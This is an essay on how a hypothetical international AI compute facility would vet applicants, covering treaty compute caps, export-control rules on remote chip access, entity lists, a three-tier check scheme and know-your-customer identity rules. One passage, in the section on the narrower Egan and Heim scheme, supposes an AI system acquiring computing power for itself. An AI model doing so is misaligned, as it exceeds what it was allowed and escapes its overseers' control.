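# Vetting applicants for access to an international AI compute facility

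## What the facility would be and what vetting has to find out

A pooled AI compute facility would be a computing centre that several states own or run together and that allots time on its machines to approved applicants. "Compute" means the processing power used to create an AI model, which is called training, and to run it afterwards. Staff vet applicants to decide whom to approve, checking who each applicant is, who controls it and whether its stated purpose is believable. Monitoring what approved users do with the machines is a separate job, with its own tools.

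No such facility exists. The idea comes from proposals to limit AI by treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology those treaties would need, describes the proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

### Why a cap would create applicants

Most treaty proposals start from compute because it depends on costly chips that governments can find, count and withhold, and that come from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. Their suggested limits on the computation used for a single model run from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals would also reserve all work above a certain threshold for one joint international laboratory.

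A cap on AI computing can make chip owners apply for access to a facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a declared, monitored building. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that the field uses as a yardstick; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into somebody else's building and use them remotely.

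A university with 24 H100s in a basement would have to use the shared facility instead, and one that had been saving up for its first cluster would probably have to request computing time there. Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, among the benefits that could persuade states to join, though they don't propose a jointly owned centre. For a country with no data centres of its own, a pooled facility is the obvious way to provide that access. They model their preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties similarly accept limits and expect a share of the peaceful technology in return.

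Part of this demand may disappear if chip controls improve. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into known buildings because nobody can yet police them reliably from a distance. They think on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state are perhaps two to five years of development away. With such controls, small owners could keep their hardware, but the many people who never had any would still need access to compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" in which academics, smaller firms and most of the world work with orders of magnitude less compute than a few large organisations. A cap on new clusters would make it harder for them to catch up by buying hardware.

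### The nearest existing things

Europe comes closest to such a facility with EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers. According to *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026), the Union and the states each supply 45% of the money and private partners supply 10%. EuroHPC owns the machines outright or jointly with states and private partners, and it may sell no more than a fifth of its own share of the computing time. The EU is adding 19 "AI Factories" to this network, and Kapoor (2026), in *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, puts the expected investment in supercomputers and factories at €10 billion for 2021–2027. In July 2026 the EU also invited bids for up to seven far larger "gigafactories". The call is worth €30 billion, though Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*,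 found that only about €1 billion had been committed.

The United States has the National AI Research Resource, a public-private scheme that gives American researchers computing time, data and models. According to the NSF, the federal science agency behind it, a new operations centre will run the national portal and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. Bruch (2026) reports a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the centre. Britain has its own AI Research Resource. The best working example of sharing across many countries is the computing grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) cites it as an example of sharing costs by pledge. The grid's users belong to physics collaborations, so much of their identity is already established before they log in.

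Another proposal is a "CERN for AI", which the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has endorsed. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. They propose starting with European states and trusted partners such as Canada, widening membership in tiers to protect sensitive technology, and renting out computing capacity for income. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies could pool funds for very large clusters. Both proposals are for members-only groups that would build advanced AI, and their main vetting problem is deciding whom to admit.

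These all differ from the hypothetical facility in two ways that matter for vetting. They serve a community that somebody already knows, and anyone they turn away can rent chips from Amazon the same day.

### Measuring what an applicant asks for

Applicants request computing time in GPU-hours, but treaties are written in terms of operations, so whoever reads the applications has to convert between the two. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and is the usual unit for allotting time. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computing a job takes. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, measured in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes total operations from speed because regulators may want to limit either.

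An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Real jobs fall well short of that, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, assume 40% utilisation, which gives:

990 × 10^12 × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

A run at the 10^24 limit therefore takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, or a thousand H100s for a month. The utilisation figure is worth asking about because it changes how long a run takes. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which is correct at full utilisation, but at 40% they would take about eighteen days.

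An hour on one chip can provide more computation than an hour on another. US export controls compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

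The level of the cap would strongly affect who applies. At the $5 per GPU-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023, 10^21 FLOP costs about $3,500 and 10^25 about $35 million. A treaty that sent everything above 10^21 FLOP to supervised machines would bring in thousands of doctoral students, while with a cap of 10^25 the applicants would mostly be companies and governments.

### Four questions

The vetting staff need to know who is applying, who controls the applicant, which state the applicant has ties to, and whether the stated use is believable. These questions are the same for every applicant, but the things to look for vary a good deal.

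| | State | University | Firm | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is applying? | The ministry or agency, and its authority to sign | The institution or one laboratory, plus the people who will log in | The registered company and its account holders | The person behind the passport and email address |
| Who controls it? | The officials who direct the agency | The governing board, major funders and outside partners | The human owners and any parent company | An employer, or whoever pays for the work |
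| Which state has ties to it? | Known at once; the issue is civil or military | Defence contracts, state grants, joint laboratories | State shareholders, state funding, official direction | Government employment, stipends with duties attached |
| Is the use believable? | Fit with public programmes and budgets | Fit with publications and grants | Fit with products, staff and revenue | Fit with past work and the size of the request |

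When the applicant is a firm, finding out who controls it usually takes the most work. It may be owned by another company, which may have an owner of its own, up to the ultimate parent at the top of the chain. The beneficial owner is the person who really owns or controls the business, whatever names appear on its papers. Heim and Egan would have compute providers collect details of beneficial owners and key staff because shell companies can hide them. The risk is that a front company will apply in its own name on behalf of someone the facility would refuse.

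A university rarely hides its existence or legal form, but it is difficult to vet because the institution signs for access and other people use the compute. A professor with a civilian grant may share a laboratory with a defence project, and a foreign ministry may pay for the scholarship of the doctoral student who holds the password. Either arrangement could count as state affiliation, which covers ownership, funding, direction and staffing, but neither would appear in the university's charter.

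Lone researchers have no ownership chain to trace, and there is little else about them to check. An invented person with a plausible idea can send in much the same application as a real new graduate with a good one. Requiring a sponsor (a state or institution that vouches for an applicant and answers for the applicant's conduct) would help a great deal, but it would also shut out people whom nobody will vouch for.

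Reviewers can partly judge whether an application is believable by comparing the computing time requested with the work proposed. For example, a small team that requests 700,000 GPU-hours to adapt an existing model to spot crop disease is asking for enough to train a large model from scratch. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, gives this kind of mismatch as its example of what a provider should report. However, a dishonest applicant who asks for a modest amount will pass this test.

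### What banking supplies

Banks have asked versions of these questions for decades through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which developed as a defence against money laundering. The customer first says who they are (identification). The bank checks the claim against documents and registers, and compares the names with those of listed parties, meaning people and organisations under sanctions or export controls (verification). It then judges how much risk the customer poses and sets its scrutiny accordingly (risk rating). It continues to check the customer afterwards, because owners and behaviour can change (continued review).

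Egan and Heim (2023) proposed extending know-your-customer duties to firms that rent out AI chips in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and the US government has since proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Providers already have much of the information these checks would need. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers hold details of customer organisations and their people, and track usage for billing.

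A bank can see the transactions it is judging, but cloud firms promise their customers privacy and sometimes build systems that make it technically impossible to look inside a job. Heim and Egan accept that this makes a customer's declared purpose hard to verify. They also expect KYC to be a light burden, because they would apply it only to customers training with more than 10^26 FLOP, of whom there were very few. That expectation carries over less well to a pooled facility with a cap of 10^24, which would have no customers of that size. It would be more like a high-street bank, checking the small and medium-sized applicants whom their scheme was designed to leave alone.

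### Renting is different from owning

Export-control officials care about the end user and the end use, meaning who finally uses a product and for what. The sale is their one good chance to control a physical chip. Heim and Egan note that afterwards the seller can't oversee resale or stop the buyer from combining chips into something larger. With rented compute, an approval need not be final, because the operator can meter the compute, reduce it or shut it off at any stage.

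The same property makes it hard to control. A user can hand over a password, or run jobs for a hidden client and send back the results, without shipping anything that customs could inspect. Even renting chips openly can undermine a control on sales. Heim and Egan observed that, at the end of 2023, American rules did not stop Chinese entities from renting the chips they could not import. They also worry about customers who split a large job among several providers to stay under a threshold. The operator of a single pooled facility would see all the pieces if one applicant submitted them, but several applicants working together could still divide the job between them.

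Cutting off a user's access also works only if it happens in time. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP finishes in about three days. The result is a file, and once the user has copied it elsewhere, the operator can no longer stop them from using it.

### The two ways to fail

Vetting can fail by admitting a barred user or by refusing a legitimate one. Stricter checks admit fewer barred users, but they also refuse more legitimate ones unless the evidence improves. If a legitimate applicant is flagged as suspect (a false alarm), a second review can still prevent a refusal.

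Today, a customer wrongly refused by one cloud provider can try another or buy hardware. Under a cap, the only alternative to the facility would be hardware the treaty leaves unmonitored, which in the draft by Scher and colleagues means 16 H100s for anyone who can spend half a million dollars. At 40% utilisation, those chips deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so a run at the treaty's limit would take five years, and the owner would still need approval for it. An applicant who couldn't afford the chips would have no alternative.

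A wrongly admitted user, by contrast, still faces other safeguards. Under the same draft, inspectors would have to approve in person any run above 10^22 FLOP. This gives only limited protection, because smaller runs need no approval and a military laboratory could get useful work out of them. A wrongly refused applicant has no later safeguard unless the facility provides an appeal.

Repeatedly turning away a country's universities and firms can also weaken its commitment to the treaty. If the country signed partly for access to computing, these refusals give it less reason to stay in and more reason to keep a few chips undeclared.

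## Deciding who may apply and how deep the checks go

Admission rules wrongly exclude some applicants before anyone reads their applications. The states that run a pooled facility have to decide in advance who is eligible and how thoroughly to check each eligible applicant.

Suppose a company 14 months old asks for 400,000 H100-hours over six months. Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the company would need roughly 91 chips running continuously. At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, this is 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half the limit that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets for a training run. The 91 chips have a combined processing speed of 1.4 million TPP. At the $5 per GPU-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, the time would cost $2 million. A company this young may not yet have filed any annual accounts.

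### Where the applicant is established

The simplest admission test is the country where the applicant is legally established. A clerk can check it against a company register in minutes, and the facility then knows which government to contact if something goes wrong. The test also suits states that fund a computing centre, because they want their own universities and firms to use it.

EuroHPC JU lists 44 countries and territories as eligible for the EU's share of time on supercomputers acquired before 2020. They are the 27 EU members and partners such as Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and Ukraine. Applicants to its AI Factories choose an access mode according to how much time they need. Evaluators assess applications for the Playground and Fast Lane modes as they arrive. Fast Lane covers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and larger requests go to Large Scale, where evaluation starts after one of two cut-off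 dates each month. The time is free, and in return users acknowledge the machines in their publications, help at publicity events and file a final report.

Britain adds a condition about the work itself. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the government's guidance as of June 2026, requires applicants to carry out their projects in the UK and to aim for benefits there. The routes differ by size:

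- Gateway gives first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months.
- Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized UK-registered organisations up to 20,000 over the same period, for developing products.
- Innovator, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered between 50,000 and 150,000 over six months.

The example firm wants nearly three times the maximum that Innovator offered. It would still use less than 2% of the 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, the larger of the two British machines.

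Neither body's guidance mentions a check on who owns the applicant. That is reasonable for schemes that hand out a public subsidy, where the main concerns are the quality of the project and whether the benefit stays in the country. In a pooled facility under a cap, the same test would leave a large gap, because a foreign owner can register a British company without ever living in Britain, and its paperwork would look like any other local start-up's. The test would also turn away a harmless researcher whose government never signed the treaty.

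### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

A subsidiary may take orders from a parent in another country, so a stricter test is based on where the applicant's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The most detailed written version of this test is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comment. It took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

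The rule reverses much of BIS's earlier position. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Heim and Egan pointed out that this left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", since suppliers already needed a licence to ship such chips to the same companies. It argues that rented chips can train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation just as well as owned ones.

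A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including China. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as aimed at data centres in the embargoed countries. Officials consider each licence application case by case rather than banning the service outright.

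In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by declining to ask.

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), if an operator networks several data centres so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, their combined capacity counts toward the threshold. Without that provision, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of three buildings and stay below the threshold in all of them.

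The control also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold, say, a year after buying the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anybody in the covered countries owns or controls them, even partly or through other companies. This goes further than the licence test. A minority shareholder in Shanghai would not by itself trigger a licence requirement for a Singaporean company, because it doesn't change where the company is headquartered, but the data centre still has to look for it. The rule leaves the operator to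 decide what such a stake means. A pooled facility that copies this language should say which stakes lead to a refusal and which only to more questions.

Finally, the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption spares much ordinary business, but it is harder to check than the rest of the rule. An operator can establish a customer's headquarters from documents, but to determine whether a cluster is running a recommender, it must either trust the customer or have some view of the jobs. The same chips could also be used to train a language model later. A facility that exempted harmless uses in this way would rely on its monitoring staff to make the exemption safe.

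### What critics say about the rule, and what carries over

Some of the criticism is about procedure. Commerce skipped the usual advance notice and comment, and Johnson reports that it cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as justification. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

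Other objections concern the rule's substance. Morrison Foerster call its claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals significant but "contestable", understandably, given what BIS had been telling people since 2009. A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files reports. BIS says these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did not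 condone using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

The US government can impose such a judgement on other countries without their agreement, but a pooled facility would have those countries on its board. To apply extra checks to applicants from Malaysia, it would have to justify them to the Malaysian delegate, and citing a general risk of diversion probably wouldn't be enough.

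The list of countries carries over even less well. The American rule is meant to keep China from using American chips, but a worldwide cap would hardly work unless China joined the treaty. Chinese firms would then have a treaty claim to computing time. A headquarters test could still help exclude companies from states that refused to sign or whose rights the members had suspended. Unless the United States changed its rule, a pooled facility that used Nvidia chips and served Chinese companies above the threshold would need an American licence, wherever it was located.

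The threshold would need replacing too. TPP measures how much capacity a customer has at one moment, not how long the customer keeps it. A company with 757 H100s, just inside the American limit, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days and more than nine times that in a year. The example firm's request, spread over six months, comes to 1.4 million TPP, far below the threshold. If the firm did the same computation in one week, it would still use 400,000 hours, but it would need about 2,400 chips, or 38 million TPP, about three times the threshold. BIS may have chosen capacity because a chip exporter knows how many chips it is shipping but can't know how long anyone will run them. The operator of a pooled facility meters every hour, so it can count total use.

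A drafter should also make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for access by "companies". Nine companies like the example firm would be enough to cross the threshold if their use were combined, but would raise no issue if it applied to each company separately.

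Congress has also been working on a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would explicitly put remote access to controlled technology under export-control law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. House passage alone does not make the bill law, but the November rule rests on powers that Commerce already claimed under the 2018 act. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. A statute would mainly give the rule a firmer legal basis, since an agency that said for years that cloud computing was outside its authority is easier to challenge when it reverses its position.

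### Names on a list

The third test is whether the applicant is a listed party, whatever its country. The main American example is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers may not ship controlled goods to without a licence. A computer can check each applicant's name in seconds. A listed organisation knows it is listed and can contest the decision. The best argument for lists over any test based on countries is that they don't penalise others in the same country.

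Lists lag behind events. By the law firm Miller Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 entities in 2025, in March, September and October, and none in the first half of 2026. A company that opened in October 2025 and started reselling chips to barred customers in January 2026 would not have been on the list before July.

On 23 November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce had stalled the listing for months, despite pressure from the Treasury secretary and others, until a scandal at Nvidia made the matter public. If those reports are right, the government already suspected Megaspeed and had the power to act, but anyone screening customers against the list during those months would have found nothing.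 For the example firm, a clean result is close to worthless, because almost any company 14 months old would pass.

Lists can also name approved applicants. The American validated end-user programme, which BIS extended to data centres, lets exporters ship to pre-approved entities under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have gone further. It would have named one kind of approved user in the regulations, with a cumulative allocation of total processing performance (TPP), according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Pre-approval works well for a large university that applies every year. But if it became the normal route to access, new applicants would wait while established ones used up the hours.

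A pooled facility would also have to decide whose list to use. Adopting the American list would give the United States a veto over other members' companies, and China would surely ask for the same power. Members could start with United Nations sanctions and add names by vote, but I expect the list would be short and grow slowly, because every addition would offend at least one board member.

### Judging case by case

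The remaining option is to let officials weigh each applicant on the evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved in this direction in January 2026 for some exports to China and Macau. It switched from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. For an application to qualify, the buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures against unauthorised remote access, and an outside laboratory must confirm what the chips can do before they leave the United States. BIS also wants a list of remote users who are located, or have an ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

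This is the only one of the four tests that lets officials allow for an odd but innocent history, or notice that a company with an acceptable address and no listed owners has no apparent reason to want the access it requests. It is also slow. Two officials can reach different answers on the same file, a refused applicant may struggle to work out what to appeal against, and the reports about Megaspeed suggest that outside pressure can influence discretionary decisions. The January rule reduces some of these problems by stating the conditions in advance. A facility could also publish its default answer for common kinds of applicant, so that officials have to give reasons when they depart from it.

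With thousands of applicants, a facility could not vet everyone this thoroughly. It would be sensible to run the quick checks on all applicants and reserve the slower ones for cases where a mistake would matter most. Confirming that an applicant is established in a member state and searching for listed parties take very little time. Finding the ultimate parent can take days, and a full review of the evidence may take weeks.

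### Whether bigger requests should get deeper checks

The size of the request is the obvious basis for deciding which applicants get the most thorough checks. Larger allocations can be used to do more damage, and they are rarer, so a small staff can review each one carefully. A doctoral student who wants $500 of computing time should not have to submit the same paperwork as a multinational company. Many students would give up, and the facility's count of refusals would not include them.

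Export control offers precedents for basing checks on size. For certain transactions, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required buyers to certify that they would not pass the chips, or rented access to them, outside a group of 18 favoured destinations. According to JD Supra, once a shipment's cumulative total passed 253,000,000 TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export. EuroHPC and the British scheme also sort by size, but their routes for large projects exist to judge quality and provide little evidence on whether size predicts bad intent.

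One argument against tiers is that the size of a request is a poor guide to who is making it, since a military laboratory can ask for only 5,000 hours. Adapting an existing model to a harmful purpose also takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so a dangerous project may fit in the lowest tier. Dishonest applicants can use published thresholds to keep their requests in a lower tier. The risk from small requests grows as algorithms improve, because the same number of hours produces a more capable model each year.

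These objections are good reasons to run some checks even in the bottom tier, but weaker reasons to treat everyone alike. If the facility ran the deepest checks on every student, its reviewers would have less time for the companies asking for millions of dollars' worth of chips. If it ran only the lightest checks on every company, it would barely vet them. A reasonable compromise is to check identity and listed parties at every size, let size determine how closely staff look into ownership and purpose, and allow staff to move any applicant up a tier when something looks wrong. Staff should have to record the reason for each move, because otherwise they will use this power mainly on applicants from unpopular countries.

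### A three-tier scheme

The table shows one way to decide who may apply and how deep the checks go. Its figures are illustrative and assume a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, with a 10^24 FLOP limit on training.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours requested, added up over 12 months | Up to 7,000 | 7,000 to 50,000 | Above 50,000 |
| Approximate computation | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP | Above 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
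| Value at $5 an hour | Up to $35,000 | $35,000 to $250,000 | Above $250,000 |
| Checks | Identity, place of establishment, listed parties | The same, plus the ultimate parent, the people who will log in, and a comparison of the purpose with past work | The same, plus all significant owners, state affiliation, and evidence for the end use |
| Who decides | Software, with a person reviewing any flag | One reviewer | Two reviewers, case by case, with written reasons |
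| Target time | Two days | Two weeks | Six weeks |

The lower threshold is 10^22 FLOP because the draft treaty starts to require approval for training runs at that level. The upper threshold, 50,000 GPU-hours, comes from EuroHPC, and Britain's Innovator route started at the same figure. Neither EuroHPC nor Britain chose it with security in mind, but administrators already have experience handling requests above and below it.

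The hours in the table are H100-hours, so staff would convert requests for other chips before applying the limits. Otherwise an applicant could move to a lower tier by requesting fewer hours on a faster machine. Adding up each applicant's hours over the past 12 months accounts for small requests made every few weeks, but not for several applicants who share a job without disclosing it. The members would also need to revisit both limits regularly, perhaps every year, as algorithms improve.

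The example firm's request is eight times the upper line, which puts the firm in tier 3. It would stay there even if it cut the request by 80%. If the top tier instead started at the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, the firm would reach only 12% of that threshold and avoid the deepest checks, even though it is asking for more than half of the computation that the treaty allows in a single training run.

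The tier 3 checks are difficult for a young company, which has little past work to show and may run out of money while it waits. One remedy is to release the time in stages. Once the firm had passed the tier 2 checks, the facility could let it start with 50,000 chip-hours, enough to keep 91 chips busy for about 23 days, while reviewers finished the rest. The firm could use about 7 × 10^22 FLOP before its checks were complete, but the facility accepts the same risk with every applicant at the top of tier 2.

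## Confirming who the applicant is

Every tier includes an identity check. Staff have to establish that the applicant exists, that the person filling in the form is the applicant or has authority to act for it, and that the same person hasn't already applied under another name. A commercial cloud provider may not mind serving one customer twice, but duplicate applications would let someone get around a pooled facility's tier limits. If 100 invented researchers each got 7,000 GPU-hours, the most that tier 1 allows, they would have 700,000 hours in total, or about 10^24 FLOP. The person behind them could use all of it on one model by training it a little further under each name and passing the file to the next.

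### The American template

The US Commerce Department wrote a detailed set of identity rules for cloud providers in January 2024, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was only a proposal, but a facility could adapt much of it. Commenters had told the department that providers collected no standard set of details from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. The proposal would have made them collect from each foreign customer:

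- a full legal name or, for an organisation, every name it has done business under
- a street address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

An organisation would also have had to state which country's law it was formed under and name its beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25% of it.

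BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. A pooled facility has more reason to collect them. Names are a poor way to spot duplicates, since many people share a name and a single Arabic or Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. Numbers can miss duplicates too, because a renewed passport usually has a new number and some people hold two passports.

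To verify these details, a provider could use documents, other methods, or both. If it used documents, it had to state which ones it would accept and how it would test them. The proposal doesn't list the other methods. American banks follow a similar rule, and they compare a customer's details with public databases and credit files or contact the customer directly. The provider had to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was, a standard well below certainty.

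The proposal is especially useful on how to handle failed checks. It would have required each provider to decide in advance when to refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when to close an account it still couldn't verify. The provider would also have needed a way to help genuine customers who failed the checks or whose details had been stolen. Every year, it would have had to tell Commerce how many foreign accounts remained unverified and when it would close them.

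BIS asked for comments on whether customers should get access before verification was complete. A pooled facility should not give applicants access to the chips before then, since revoking it afterward may be too late. Letting them read the manuals and prepare their code would do little harm.

### Resellers, records and reports

Foreign resellers, which rent computing from an American provider and sell it on, would have needed their own identity programmes. The provider would have had to give Commerce a reseller's written programme within ten days of a request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed a problem. A pooled facility may never sell to a reseller, but a national research agency that shares out its country's hours would be in much the same position. The facility could hold the agency to the same duties.

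Providers would have had to keep identity records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. The records would have had to include a copy or description of each document and an explanation of how staff resolved any discrepancy. Only employees who needed the records would have had access to them.

A provider could have avoided the identity rules by running an approved programme against abuse. Commerce would have considered how well the programme detected warning signs, whether the provider shared analysis with other firms, and whether it cooperated with police. This exemption suits a rule about hacking, where conduct matters more than identity, but it suits a pooled facility less well because a barred laboratory could use the machines without otherwise breaking the rules.

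Even exempt providers would have had to report, within 15 days, large training runs by foreign customers for models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and any theft of model weights or similar breach in the past four years. Commerce left the technical threshold for a later rule.

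BIS estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and filing the record would take 20 minutes on average. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time employees. A facility with applicants from a hundred countries would probably need longer per application. BIS put the total cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, partly because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837.

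### What became of the proposal

Two executive orders gave the proposal its legal basis. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the first, Executive Order 13984, to the SolarWinds hack, in which operators linked to Russia entered US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. President Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It required Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the work stalled after industry objected. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, revived the work and added the reports on training runs and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

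Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the training reports and the most explicit basis for the reseller duty. Trump's 2021 order is still in force, so Commerce could finish the identity rules without new authority from the president.

The 2024 proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of that year. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence because the review covers export controls and the proposal belongs to a different part of the regulations. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is further evidence, since it uses export licences instead. As of December 2026, the 2024 text is best treated as an unfinished draft. No provider has had to follow it, so there are no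 figures on how many impostors it would catch or how many honest customers it would delay.

### A narrower scheme, and the objections to both

Egan and Heim had proposed something narrower a few months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government would set a compute threshold, measured in total operations, and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customers who matched the government's high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would build a team to run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt matching rules.

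Commerce would have checked foreign customers, including those on free trials, while Egan and Heim would check anyone above the threshold. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to verify that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tried to acquire computing power for itself. A facility that accepts applications online needs the same safeguard, because software can fill in a form and write a plausible research plan.

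The most obvious objection is that malicious customers will lie. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the programme depended on them telling the truth about their name, nationality and location. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology think tank ITIF, listed ways around it, including stolen identities, shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market. ITIF doubted that the rules would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

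I think this objection is stronger against the original purpose than against vetting for compute. Hackers need a cheap server for a few hours and can then abandon it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, and an invented company has to survive scrutiny throughout. Allison and Triolo write that officials could defend the proposal by arguing that the reporting rules would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies with the money and skill to train the most advanced models. Neither reply helps much in tier 1, where requests are small and applicants are numerous.

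Industry also rejected the comparison with banks. Voci pointed out that banks have worldwide standards for verifying identity, whereas foreign cloud providers generally don't verify it. American firms would therefore bear a cost that their rivals avoided. ITIF added that providers would have to examine identity papers and company registrations remotely, in many languages, and that American customers would have to prove who they were too, since otherwise any foreigner could claim to be American. Under a worldwide cap, the members could write one standard and check everybody against it, but they would still have to read provincial company certificates in unfamiliar scripts.

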